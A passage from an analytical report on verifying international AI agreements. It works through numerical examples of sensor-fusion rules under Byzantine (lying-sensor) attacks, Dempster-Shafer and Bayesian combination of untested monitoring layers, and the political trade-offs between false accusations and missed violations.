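where a gap is the detection probability minus the false alarm probability. Attackers who pool their readings before lying make fewer mistakes, so their gap widens and the share they need falls. In the running example the honest gap is 0.55. If attackers first combine readings in groups of six under a 3-of-6 rule, their gap is 0.82 and they need 40% of the sensors.

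In a 2009 paper, Marano, Matta and Tong considered attackers who know for certain whether there is a violation. These attackers have a gap of 1, so the formula gives a blinding share of 0.55/1.55, or 35%. At that share, the centre receives alarms from 39% of sensors whether or not there is a violation. The formula gives 50% only if the honest sensors are also perfect, though Kallas gives 50% as the blinding share for such attackers in every case. Kailkhura and colleagues consider perfect knowledge unrealistic, though useful as a bound.

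The formula uses only each sensor's own alarm rates, but attackers who coordinate still risk detection, because sensors that send the same false report at the same time are correlated.

Networks that add up full scores can be easier to blind. *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks* (2015) shows that two corrupted nodes out of six can be enough to make the average total the same under both hypotheses. Larger lies reduce the share of corrupted nodes needed. In the power meter example, a violation shifts an honest score by 1.9. Attackers who know the truth need a third of the sensors if they shift each of their scores by 2.85 in the misleading direction, or a sixth if they shift each by 5.7. Sorting scores into a few bands, as in the two-bit reports described earlier, limits how much any one lie can change the total.

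*Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) extends the theory to such graded reports. With four grades, attackers who replace each true grade with one of the other three at random must control three-quarters of the sensors to blind the centre. If they know how a violation shifts the grades, they can use that knowledge to choose the replacements, and they again need only half.

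### Finding and removing liars

Below the blinding threshold, the centre can look for sensors that are often wrong. Rawat and colleagues proposed a method in which the centre makes a provisional decision in each of several periods, counts how often each sensor agreed with those decisions, drops the sensors with low scores and decides again. They report that this removes attackers quickly, but that no reputation scheme helps once attackers exceed a certain share of the sensors.

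Kallas tested this method on simulated networks of 100 sensors, 46 of them corrupt, over four periods. An honest sensor was right 80% of the time. Without removal, the centre decided wrongly 27% of the time, and counting agreements reduced this to 20%. A softer score, which accounts for how confidently the centre can infer what each sensor really observed, reduced it to 14%. The attackers did best by inverting every report, even though this made them easier to identify. The results are much better with fewer attackers. In another scheme that Kallas reviews, the centre had a more than 95% chance of isolating the attackers when they made up less than 40% of the network, and it removed almost no honest sensors.

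Removing a corrupt sensor also discards information, because a sensor that always inverts its reports is as useful as an honest one once the centre has identified it. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (2015) therefore derives a rule that keeps every report and decides about all the periods together, weighing each possible set of corrupt sensors. Kallas gives results for 20 sensors that are each wrong 10% of the time, again over four periods. If each sensor is independently corrupt with probability 30%, the error rate is 3.5%. If the centre knows that exactly six are corrupt, the error rate is 0.04%. Most of the difference arises because half or more of the 20 sensors are corrupt 4.8% of the time in the first case. With nine corrupt sensors instead of six, the error rate is 5.5% even when the centre knows the number.

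The best attack also changes when the centre knows how many sensors are lying. If exactly six sensors lie and always invert their reports, a centre that expects this will be wrong in only 0.0005% of decisions. The attackers do better by inverting half their reports at random, which makes those reports uninformative rather than misleading.

#### Reputation when violations are rare

These simulations assume both hypotheses are equally likely, and reputation can fail badly when they are not. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a violation and somebody has silenced one of the six layers. Under 3-of-6, an honest layer's report differs from the finding in about 5% of checks, mostly because of its own false alarms. The silenced layer's report differs in only about 0.2%, so it would have the best reputation of the six.

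It is safer to compare each layer with the error rates that an honest one should have. A layer with a 5% false alarm probability per check has only a 0.2% chance of raising no alarms in 120 checks, or a year at ten sites, so a long silence is suspicious. Inspectors can test a layer more directly by staging violations, if its operators cannot tell which checks are staged. An honest layer would miss five staged violations in a row only 1% of the time. Inspectors can also run a trusted instrument beside a doubtful one and look for disagreements.

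Comparisons of this sort can work even when most sensors are corrupt. *Adaptive Learning of Byzantines' Behavior in Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (2011) reports a method that learns each sensor's behaviour over time and identifies attackers whatever their share. But Kallas points out that comparison with honest sensors fails if corrupt sensors produce the same statistics. The 2015 survey of attacks on cognitive radio networks describes coordinated attackers who imitate honest error rates and escape detection even when the centre has some trusted sensors. A layer that reports honestly until the one check that matters can't be identified from its past behaviour either, because it has no earlier false reports.

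#### Assigning monitors at random

Random assignment does not depend on a record. Suppose a regime has 30 interchangeable monitors, three of which belong to an accuser and always raise alarms, and each check uses six under the 3-of-6 rule. If the accuser could choose where its monitors went, it could produce a false finding at any site. If the regime draws the six by lot, the accuser can't pick its target, and all three of its monitors end up at a given site in only 0.5% of checks. The false alarm probability at that site is still about 3.2%, 14 times the rate without corruption, mostly because one or two corrupt monitors coincide with honest mistakes.

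### Six layers are not a large network

A regime can randomise only within a layer, for example by choosing which team conducts the interviews or which meter goes to which site. It cannot pick its six layers at random from a pool, because layers such as whistleblower programmes and power meters are not interchangeable.

The blinding threshold is also a poor guide for so few layers. If exactly three of the six always invert their reports, the centre can still learn from the number of alarms, provided it knows that three invert. Exactly three layers alarm in 75% of checks on a complying party and in 32% of checks on a cheating one, so any other count favours a violation by a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. Corrupting half the sensors blinds the centre completely only when each is corrupt independently of the others. A single false accuser is only 17% of six layers, well below the thresholds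 above for yes-or-no reports, but it multiplies false findings by ten under the 3-of-6 rule.

The best attack can differ too. Kailkhura and colleagues found that several results for very large networks do not hold for finite ones when the fusion centre does not know the attackers' strategy. If the attackers do not know k either, they can aim to make individual reports wrong as often as possible. With the running example's error rates, inverting every report achieves this only if more than one check in 13 involves a violation. If violations are rarer, raising an alarm every time makes more reports wrong.

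In a treaty, which layers are corrupted would depend on who corrupts them. A government controls what its own intelligence agencies report, and a host state has more influence over equipment and staff on its territory than over foreign intelligence. An analysis should therefore calculate what each party could do with the layers it can influence. If an accuser controlled only national intelligence, the 3-of-6 rule's false alarm probability could rise to 2.3%. If a host state could silence all three technical layers through one false declaration, the rule would need alarms from all three human layers, and the detection probability would fall from 82% to 22%.

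## How can evidence from untested layers be combined?

For most of the layers that Baker and colleagues propose, nobody yet knows the error rates that the Chair-Varshney rule requires. Experts can only judge how likely each layer is to work. Dempster-Shafer theory combines these judgements while leaving some belief unassigned. Bayesian methods instead average over the error rates each layer might have.

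### Assigning belief to "unknown"

*Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (Dempster, 1967) replaced single probabilities with upper and lower ones and gave a rule for combining sources. Glenn Shafer turned this into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. His memoir *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016) explains that the aim was to let people commit some of their belief to a group of hypotheses without dividing it among the individual hypotheses.

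Ordinary probability requires dividing all of the probability among the possibilities, even when there is no evidence for how to divide it. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, give the example of an expert who puts the chance that component A caused a failure at 30% and knows nothing about components B and C. The usual practice is to split the remaining 70% equally, which gives B and C 35% each.

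In Dempster-Shafer theory, a mass function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each set of hypotheses, and the numbers add up to 1. For a treaty, the sets are {violation}, {compliance} and {violation, compliance}. Mass on the last set means "unknown". Two further quantities follow from the masses:

- Belief in a hypothesis is the total mass on sets that contain nothing else.
- Plausibility is the total mass on sets that include the hypothesis. It equals 1 minus the belief in the opposite.

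*Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2021) describes a machine that sends only true messages in its normal mode and behaves unpredictably in its faulty mode. If the machine is in its normal mode with probability p, its message receives mass p and "unknown" receives mass 1 − p.

Suppose experts estimate a 70% chance that a network tap works and a 60% chance that an on-chip security feature works. Assume a working layer is always right. If the tap raises an alarm, the mass is 0.7 on violation and 0.3 on unknown. Belief in a violation is then 70%, and the plausibility of a violation is 100%. Belief in compliance is zero, not 30%, because a broken tap is no evidence that the party complied.

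### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other and assigning the product to the hypotheses that the two masses' sets share. If the sets share none, the rule discards the product and scales up the remaining products to sum to 1.

When both layers alarm, the evidence is uninformative only if both are broken. The probability of that is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, so belief in a violation is 88%. Shafer notes that Bishop George Hooper stated the same rule for two independent witnesses in the seventeenth century.

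If the tap alarms and the on-chip feature reports no violation, the products are:

| | On-chip feature works (60%) | On-chip feature is broken (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tap works (70%) | Contradiction, 42% | Violation, 28% |
| Tap is broken (30%) | Compliance, 18% | Unknown, 12% |

Discarding the contradiction and dividing the other products by 0.58 gives 48% for violation, 31% for compliance and 21% for unknown. Belief in a violation is 48% and its plausibility is 69%.

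#### What 88% belief means

Judea Pearl, in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, interprets belief as the probability that the evidence proves the claim. The 88% belief after two alarms is therefore not the probability of a violation, and it doesn't account for how common violations are.

An analyst can add a base rate as a third source. If one check in 1,000 involves a violation, Dempster's rule lowers the belief in a violation from 88% to 0.8%. Given the two alarms alone, violation has a plausibility of 1 and compliance has a plausibility of 0.12. Their ratio, 8.3, acts as a likelihood ratio. For a single alarm from a layer with reliability r, the ratio is 1/(1 − r), which is 3.3 for the tap and 2.5 for the on-chip feature. An ordinary alarm in the running example has a ratio of 12, so the two untested layers together provide weaker evidence than one tested layer.

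Sentz and Ferson write that the true probability lies between belief and plausibility. Shafer and Denœux both deny that belief functions are simply bounds on an unknown probability. The example supports Shafer and Denœux, since 0.8% is far outside the range of 88% to 100%. A minister who took the 88% as the chance of a violation would commit the base-rate fallacy.

### Zadeh's counterexample

The best-known criticism of the theory concerns how Dempster's rule treats contradictions. In an example retold by Sentz and Ferson, the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh imagined two doctors examining one patient. One gives meningitis a 99% probability and a brain tumour 1%, while the other gives concussion 99% and a brain tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and the product of their probabilities for it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The rule discards the other 99.99% as contradictory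 and scales the probability of a tumour up to 100%.

The same thing could happen in test ban monitoring. If one source assigned 99% to an earthquake and 1% to a nuclear test, and another assigned 99% to a mine blast and 1% to a nuclear test, the rule would assign 100% to a nuclear test.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if the analyst treats the doctors' numbers as likelihoods, because each doctor assigned zero to the other's preferred diagnosis. But the result of Dempster's rule doesn't show that nearly all the evidence was contradictory.

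#### Discounting and other rules

One remedy is to discount each source before combining them, by reducing every mass by a chosen percentage and moving the difference to "unknown". With a discount of only 1% for each doctor, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 49% each and the tumour 1.5%. Sentz and Ferson also describe a version by Shafer that averages the discounted beliefs, which gives the tumour about 1%.

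Other rules change what happens to the contradictory mass. Yager's rule moves it to "unknown". Smets's transferable belief model, developed as a separate theory, leaves it on the empty set as a sign that the truth may be something nobody listed. The disjunctive rule assumes only that at least one source is reliable, so it assigns each product to the set of hypotheses that either source allows. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistics package, applies the disjunctive rule to the two doctors.

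| Method | Belief in a tumour | Plausibility of a tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 100% | 100% |
| 1% discount, then Dempster's rule | 1.5% | 2% |
| Yager's rule | 0.01% | 100% |
| Smets's model | 0.01%, with 99.99% on the empty set | 0.01% |
| Disjunctive rule | 0.01% | 2% |

The disjunctive rule handles the example of the doctors well but is a poor choice for a treaty, because a second alarm doesn't strengthen the first. If the tap and the on-chip feature both alarm, the rule gives a violation a belief of only 42%, less than either alarm alone. When the two layers disagree, Yager's rule gives a range of 28% to 82%, compared with 48% to 69% under Dempster's rule. The wider range better represents the contradiction between the layers. But Yager's rule can give different answers depending on the order in which reports arrive, unless the analyst keeps the contradictory mass separate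 until all the reports have been combined.

#### Can contradictory sources be combined at all?

Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, recast Dempster-Shafer theory in terms of database queries. Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, which dates from the same period, used this approach to argue that some evidence should not be combined. In their model, two sources can be combined only if a population could exist in which they never contradict each other about any individual.

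The tap and the on-chip feature fail this test when they disagree. At most one of them can be right, so the probabilities that each is working cannot add up to more than 100%. The experts' figures add up to 130%. The disagreement is evidence that at least one figure was too high for this check.

Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, replied with a different database model, in which masses are conditional and Zadeh's objection does not prevent using Dempster's rule. This fits Denœux's explanation of why the rule discards contradictions. The experts' figures describe the layers before anyone sees the reports. If the reports then contradict each other, the layers cannot both be working. The disagreement lowers the probability that the tap is working from 70% to 48%.

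### The assumption of independence

Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent. In his 1976 book, Shafer required "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". If an analyst enters the tap's alarm twice, belief in a violation rises from 70% to 91%, though there is no new evidence.

If nobody knows how the reliabilities of the two layers depend on each other, two alarms support a belief anywhere from 70% to 100%. It is 70% if the tap works whenever the on-chip feature does, and 100% if at least one of them always works. A later "cautious" rule, designed for overlapping evidence, gives 70%.

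Critics complained that Shafer offered only intuition for judging independence, whereas probability theory defines it. Shafer replied that a Bayesian must make the same kind of judgement before applying the formulas. This reply is persuasive for untested layers, because they have no records for checking either kind of independence.

### Averaging over unknown error rates

A Bayesian analyst assigns each unknown error rate a probability distribution. A common choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which covers rates from 0 to 100% and has a mean of a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) makes every rate equally likely. If inspectors then record x false alarms in n checks of compliant sites, the distribution becomes Beta(a + x, b + n − x).

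For a single check, only the mean matters. The probability of an alarm given compliance is the average of all possible false alarm rates, weighted by how likely each is. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is therefore

average detection probability ÷ average false alarm probability.

For the two untested layers, the analyst has to assume how a broken layer behaves. Suppose it alarms at the same rate whether or not there is a violation, and that rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so it follows Beta(1, 1) and averages 50%. With a 0.3 probability of being broken, the tap has an average false alarm probability of 0.3 × 50%, or 15%, and an average detection probability of 70% + 15%, or 85%. Its alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 85%/15%, or 5.7. The ratio for the on-chip feature is 80%/20%, or 4. If the analyst's doubts about the two layers are independent, alarms from both have a combined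 ratio of about 23, which raises a prior probability of violation of one in 1,000 to 2.2%.

#### How doubt limits what an alarm can prove

Even if the tap detected every violation, its average false alarm probability of 15% would limit the likelihood ratio of its alarm to 1/0.15, or 6.7.

Repeated alarms from the same layer help surprisingly little. Suppose the tap alarms every month for a year, and any violation would last all year. Multiplying the monthly ratios would give about a billion. But a broken tap might simply alarm all the time, and each alarm makes this more likely. The average probability that a broken tap with an unknown rate alarms twelve times in a row is 1/13, so the correct ratio is

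(0.7 + 0.3/13) ÷ (0.3/13), or about 31.

Testing at compliant sites raises the limit. Starting from Beta(1, 1), n checks without a false alarm give an average false alarm probability of 1/(n + 2), the same estimate as Laplace's rule of succession. If the detection probability is completely unknown and so averages 50%, an alarm then has a likelihood ratio of (n + 2)/2. The trusting government in the earlier example needed a ratio of 891 to be 90% sure of a violation. The number of tests required depends strongly on how many layers alarm:

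| Alarms, from different layers | Tests each layer must pass without a false alarm |
|---|---|
| One | 1,780 |
| Two | 58 |
| Three | 18 |

These figures ignore any layers that did not alarm and assume that the layers' unknown error rates are independent. They also depend on the average detection probability, which might be far below 50% against a determined state. If it were 10%, two alarms after 58 clean tests per layer would give a ratio of 36 instead of 900. Even so, several independent layers can provide strong evidence after modest testing, while a single new device would need a very long test record to do the same.

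### Reporting a range

The assumption that a broken layer is equally likely to have any alarm rate is hard to defend. A robust Bayesian analysis repeats the calculation under every reasonable assumption and reports the lowest and highest answers. Shafer credits Peter Walley with developing a related theory of imprecise probabilities, which uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

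Suppose a broken layer alarms in 10% to 100% of checks, and the prior probability of a violation is between 0.1% and 1%. Two alarms then have a likelihood ratio between 8.3 and 389, and the probability of a violation after both alarms is between 0.8% and 80%. Most of this range comes from uncertainty about the layers, since fixing the prior at 1% only narrows it to between 8% and 80%.

The lowest ratio, 8.3, equals the one from Dempster's rule. In both calculations, it corresponds to broken layers that always alarm. If sabotage made broken layers alarm only at complying sites, the ratio for two alarms would fall further, to (0.7/0.3) × (0.6/0.4), or 3.5.

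### Comparing the two methods

The table applies both methods to the same reports. The Bayesian columns use the 50% average alarm rate for broken layers.

| Reports | Dempster's rule, no base rate (belief to plausibility) | Dempster's rule, base rate of 1 in 1,000 | Bayesian, even prior | Bayesian, prior of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both alarm | 88–100% | 0.8% | 96% | 2.2% |
| Only the tap alarms | 48–69% | 0.13% | 59% | 0.14% |
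| Neither alarms | 0–12% | 0.01% | 4% | 0.004% |

With an even prior, the Bayesian probability falls inside the Dempster-Shafer range in every row. When violations are rare, two alarms from these layers are far from enough for an accusation under either method. Including or omitting the base rate changes the result more than the choice of method does, and Dempster-Shafer theory makes the base rate easier to omit.

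Governments with different priors could agree on the belief and plausibility figures from Dempster-Shafer theory. This is the theory's main attraction for a treaty, but a likelihood ratio has the same advantage. The theory is more useful when the evidence points to a group of explanations, such as "some kind of explosion", without favouring any one of them.

Both methods require judgments about the layers. A Bayesian must describe how a broken layer behaves. Dempster's rule doesn't require that description, but it does require a reliability figure for each layer, and for an untested layer that figure is as uncertain as the false alarm rate. Raising the tap's reliability from 70% to 90% increases belief after two alarms only from 88% to 96%, but triples the likelihood ratio, from 8.3 to 25.

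According to Shafer, US federal agencies widely deployed a system by John Lowrance that took intelligence analysts' ratings on a simple scale and combined their arguments using Dempster's rule and discounting. Shafer regards both theories as tools that may or may not produce a persuasive argument in a given case. He once used both on the same evidence to work out which room of a Kansas farmhouse was the oldest.

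## Which rule could members of an AI agreement accept?

A state in an AI agreement would want the fusion rule to catch other states' violations, but the same rule could also produce a false accusation against it. The rule it prefers depends on whether a missed violation or a false accusation would hurt it more, and that differs from state to state.

### What each mistake would cost

A false accusation could expose a complying state's secrets to investigators, force it to switch off data centres and cut it off from foreign markets. It could also end the agreement. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if verifiers treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and cites the overconfident intelligence on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger.

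If a violation is missed, other states keep holding back while a rival does not. The harm may be permanent, because the violator can copy a forbidden model once it exists. Daley therefore argues that detecting a prohibited training run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning. Some misses matter much less than others. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a hypothetical system that perfectly monitors 80% of a state's computing hardware. They write that whether the unmonitored 20% is tolerable depends on the political reasons for the agreement.

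Penalties affect the cost of both mistakes. Cankaya uses a model from cryptography in which a party that wants to hide its cheating is deterred if

detection probability × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating.

Under the 3-of-6 rule, which detects 82% of violations in the running example, the penalty for getting caught must be at least 1.2 times the expected gain. Under the 5-of-6 rule, which detects 23%, it must be at least 4.3 times the gain. Heavier penalties can therefore make up for weak detection, but they also make each false accusation more harmful.

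### Why a leader and a laggard want different rules

Daley considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. If neither country expects a small lead to last, both might accept monitoring to avoid surprises. But if a large enough lead brings a permanent advantage, the country behind would welcome the warning, while the leader would have little reason to take part.

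Some invented numbers show how this affects the choice of rule. Suppose the leader considers a false accusation ten times as bad as a missed violation, because a pause or a leak would hurt it more than it would hurt its rival, and one hidden run would probably not erase its lead. The laggard considers a missed violation 50 times as bad as a false accusation, because a hidden run could put the leader out of reach. A third country that does not compete at the frontier considers both errors equally bad. One check in 1,000 involves a violation, so a decade of 24,000 checks includes 24 violations. Each party's losses are measured in units of the error it minds less, so they are comparable only within a column.

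| Rule | False accusations | Missed violations | Leader's loss | Laggard's loss | Third country's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0 | 24 | 24 | 1,200 | 24 |
| 2-of-6 | 786 | 1 | 7,859 | 835 | 787 |
| 3-of-6 | 53 | 4.3 | 539 | 269 | 58 |
| 4-of-6 | 2.1 | 10.9 | 32 | 549 | 13 |
| 5-of-6 | 0.04 | 18.4 | 19 | 920 | 18 |

The leader prefers 5-of-6, the laggard 3-of-6 and the third country 4-of-6. The leader would rather have no monitoring than accept 4-of-6, the apparent compromise. Only 5-of-6 leaves all three better off than no monitoring, but it misses more than three-quarters of violations.

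The table uses the same number of violations for every rule. If monitoring deters cheating, stronger detection is worth more than the table shows. The parties' positions could also be reversed. A leader with a narrow lead might fear a hidden run more than a false accusation, and would then want a rule closer to the one the laggard prefers.

### Tolerance as a political choice

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have needed to visit some suspicious sites. Daley writes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

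Seismology alone could not settle the choice between three and seven inspections, because it also depended on how many hidden tests would matter and what chance of detection was high enough. Suppose 20 unexplained events occur each year, inspectors choose among them at random, and an inspection always recognises a test. If one of the 20 is a hidden test, three inspections have a 15% chance of finding it and seven have a 35% chance. If five are hidden tests, the chance of finding at least one is 60% with three inspections and 92% with seven.

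The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never resolved their differences. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the category that needed intrusive inspection.

Daley concludes from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification that instruments have detection limits and measurable false alarm rates, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk is "adequate" and can exploit real uncertainty. Decoupling, which American officials accused China of using at Lop Nur, was a real way to muffle a test. Opponents of a test ban assumed that decoupling would be easy and treated any remaining chance of evasion as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not determine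 what either side counted as adequate.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 to see whether agreements on more dangerous weapons were stricter. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, while START I, a treaty on American and Soviet nuclear forces, scored 59. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks.

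That explanation does not fit all the high scores. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 49, although only Iran was inspected. The scores also depend on weights that the researchers chose, and they measure how intensive the provisions are rather than how often they would miss violations or cause false accusations. Still, the scores support Gallagher's view that a weapon's danger does not by itself determine how strictly states verify controls on it.

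### Do demands for assurance and fears of espionage feed each other?

Daley's central claim is that familiar verification problems reinforce one another in AI:

1. A state fears that monitoring will reveal its secrets, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. Less data leaves more doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Domestic opponents in the monitoring state use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
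4. Meeting the higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

Better analysis software could make agreement harder. It can detect more violations in the same data, but it can also extract more secrets.

Large AI clusters are especially exposed to this problem. Daley cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos, which are fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An AI cluster is as visible as a silo, but one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes. An inspector checking a training run could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

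Whether the loop runs out of control depends on its strength. Suppose each new demand for access leads, through the four steps, to a further demand g times as large. The total is then 1 + g + g² + … times the first demand, which equals 1/(1 − g) when g is below 1. Total demands reach twice the first demand if g is 0.5 and ten times if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, they never stop growing. Daley does not estimate g, and the 1963 talks show only that a dispute over access can help to block an agreement.

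Some methods can also increase assurance without revealing more. For example, adding up the layers' scores inside a sealed system detects more violations than counting alarms and releases fewer bits. Harack and colleagues point out that most ways to make hardware show signs of tampering would not affect the inspected state's security. Cameras and other sensors could detect tampering without observing what the chips compute.

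History also gives some grounds for optimism. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, Baker (2023) reviewed the record of three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would shrink to levels that states had managed successfully in nuclear arms control. The preparations include secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete verification system that states could quickly extend.

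These preparations cover much of what Daley also wants. Daley's "filterability" requires a monitoring system to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and to let the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. No one has yet shown that this works against a hostile state. If it does, the loop should be weak, because most new assurance would not require new disclosure. If it does not, Daley's pessimism is much more convincing.

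False alarms also strengthen the loop, because each one gives inspectors a reason to look more closely at a complying site. A regime can weaken the loop by choosing a fusion rule with fewer false alarms, and by asking first questions after an alarm that a site can answer without revealing much.

### Asking questions before making an accusation

All the rules in the table above turn alarms directly into accusations. A staged procedure uses a low bar for asking confidential questions and a high bar for a public accusation. Baker and colleagues describe five possible responses to ambiguous evidence, in increasing order of severity:

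1. Request clarification. They cite a 1985 study of arms control by Krass, which recommended a permanent commission of experts to deal promptly with ambiguities and misunderstandings.
2. Investigate the suspicious site, for example by testing more samples of its work or interviewing more staff.
3. Use more intrusive checks. Tests could release more detail, and more people could examine the records, starting with the inspected state's own employees and perhaps ending with foreign inspectors reading its code.
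4. Demand a precautionary pause, in which the state turns off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability, so that a state cannot commit a major violation through a series of ambiguous ones.

#### A worked example

Suppose three alarms from the six layers trigger a confidential follow-up. If every site complies, this would happen 54 times in ten years of monthly checks at 200 sites. The follow-up confirms 2% of false alarms and 90% of real violations. Only a confirmed case leads to an accusation.

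The expected number of false accusations falls from 54 to about 1.1 (54 × 0.02), and detection falls from 82% to 74% (0.82 × 0.90). There is still a 66% chance of at least one false accusation during the decade.

| Procedure | False accusations in ten years | Violations detected | Chance that an accusation is right, if one check in 1,000 involves a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-6 alone | 54 | 82% | 27% |
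| 3-of-6, then follow-up | 1.1 | 74% | 94% |
| 4-of-6 alone | 2.1 | 54% | 86% |
| 5-of-6 alone | 0.04 | 23% | 99% |

The staged procedure produces half as many false accusations as 4-of-6 and detects many more violations. Raising k only applies a stricter standard to the same six reports, but a follow-up gathers new evidence.

It would also suit the three parties in the earlier example better than 5-of-6, the only rule they could all accept. The leader's loss falls from 19 to 17, the laggard's from 920 to 315, and the third country's from 18 to 7. These figures leave out any losses from the follow-ups themselves. The leader's gain would disappear if its loss from each investigation of a complying site were more than about 0.35% of its loss from a false accusation.

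Sending a site written questions before investigating it could reduce this burden. If the answers resolved 80% of false alarms, only about 11 complying sites would face an investigation in ten years. Investigators could then wrongly confirm up to 10% of the false alarms that reached them, and no more than 2% of all false alarms would be wrongly confirmed.

The threshold for opening a follow-up can also be too low. Setting it at two alarms would raise overall detection to 86%, but would lead to 787 investigations and about 16 false accusations in the decade.

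The example also assumes that errors in the follow-up are independent of errors in the layers. If a fifth of false alarms came from errors in a site's declaration, and investigators relied on the same declaration and confirmed all of those alarms, about 12 false accusations would remain instead of one. A follow-up should therefore use different records, equipment and staff wherever possible.

#### Delays, pauses and partial penalties

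A violator can keep training its model while investigators work. Checking sites weekly instead of monthly would give earlier warning, but would raise false alarms from 54 to about 232 if the false alarm probability per check stayed the same. Daley recommends monitoring during training, a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such as extra inspections.

A precautionary pause can stop a suspected violation at a declared site, but not at a hidden one. Baker and colleagues warn of a high economic cost, which is true for the paused site, but the total depends on the fusion rule. If every 3-of-6 alarm led to a two-week pause, complying sites would lose about 0.1% of their computing time over the decade, compared with about 12% under OR. A rival could also use pauses to slow a competitor, so it is important that several parties have to approve any enforcement action, as Baker and colleagues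 suggest.

Partial penalties are risky at an early stage. Suppose a state received a tenth of the full penalty whenever exactly two layers raised an alarm. Complying parties would incur the equivalent of about 73 full penalties in ten years, while violators whose cheating triggered exactly two alarms would incur about a third of one. A partial penalty makes more sense after an investigation finds that a violation is likely but cannot prove it.

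### Who should combine the evidence?

Daley proposes a technical secretariat, jointly governed by the parties. It would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request access to suspicious sites. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. If a secretariat applies a published rule, every member can calculate the rule's error rates and check that it treats all states alike. But the secretariat can use only the evidence that members give it, and they may not trust its staff.

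A joint commission gives governments more control over the finding, but if every party must agree, an accused state can veto any finding against itself. Majority voting may not solve this. On a panel with one member from the accuser, one from the accused and one neutral member, the first two votes will probably cancel out, leaving the neutral member to decide. If the panel has three neutral members and a finding needs three of the five votes, two of the neutral members must be convinced. If each wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms and rightly confirms 85% of violations, and their errors are independent, the panel wrongly confirms 2.8% of false alarms and rightly confirms 94% of violations. In practice they would read the same evidence, so their errors would overlap.

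Cankaya's sealed computers must also agree, but computers that haven't been tampered with should reach the same result from the same records. A disagreement triggers an investigation, so a state cannot use its computer as a veto without being noticed. This works better for checking a calculation than for deciding whether an unusual result was deliberate.

If each state combines the evidence for itself, any member can make an accusation, so the membership as a whole follows an OR rule. Suppose ten states each make a false accusation in 0.1% of checks on complying sites. Over 24,000 such checks, about 24 would lead to false accusations if the states always made the same mistakes, and about 239 would if their mistakes were independent.

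#### Secret intelligence

States will also use secret intelligence, which Baker and colleagues describe as harder for third parties to verify than the other layers. A state that adds it to the shared evidence applies a rule that nobody else can inspect. Other members cannot tell whether that state has strong evidence, a low standard of proof or a political motive, and an accused state cannot answer evidence it has not seen.

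One possible compromise is to let members open an inquiry based on secret intelligence but not use that intelligence as proof. An accusation would then need confirmation from evidence that other members could examine. Inquiries would still need a limit. In the running example, intelligence gives a false alarm in 5% of checks, so allowing inquiries based on intelligence alone would lead to about 1,200 at complying sites over the decade. Requiring an alarm from at least one other layer would reduce that to about 270. A yearly quota would limit the number directly, but the parties would have to negotiate its size, as negotiators did in 1963.

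No procedure can stop a government from acting on its own intelligence or leaving the agreement. A joint finding still matters because other members would be more willing to support penalties based on evidence they had seen.

Third countries might help with sensitive investigations. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes Australia as a provider of AI verification. Harack and colleagues describe a data centre in neutral territory where human assessors could examine confidential material if automated tests were inconclusive. An assessor would send both sides one bit per judgement. Afterwards, assessors might be barred from working for any state or major AI company for some years. In an extreme case they might have to live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues consider such isolation unworkable in most circumstances, but possibly worth keeping in reserve if the agreement might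 otherwise collapse.

### What AI verification proposals say about false alarms

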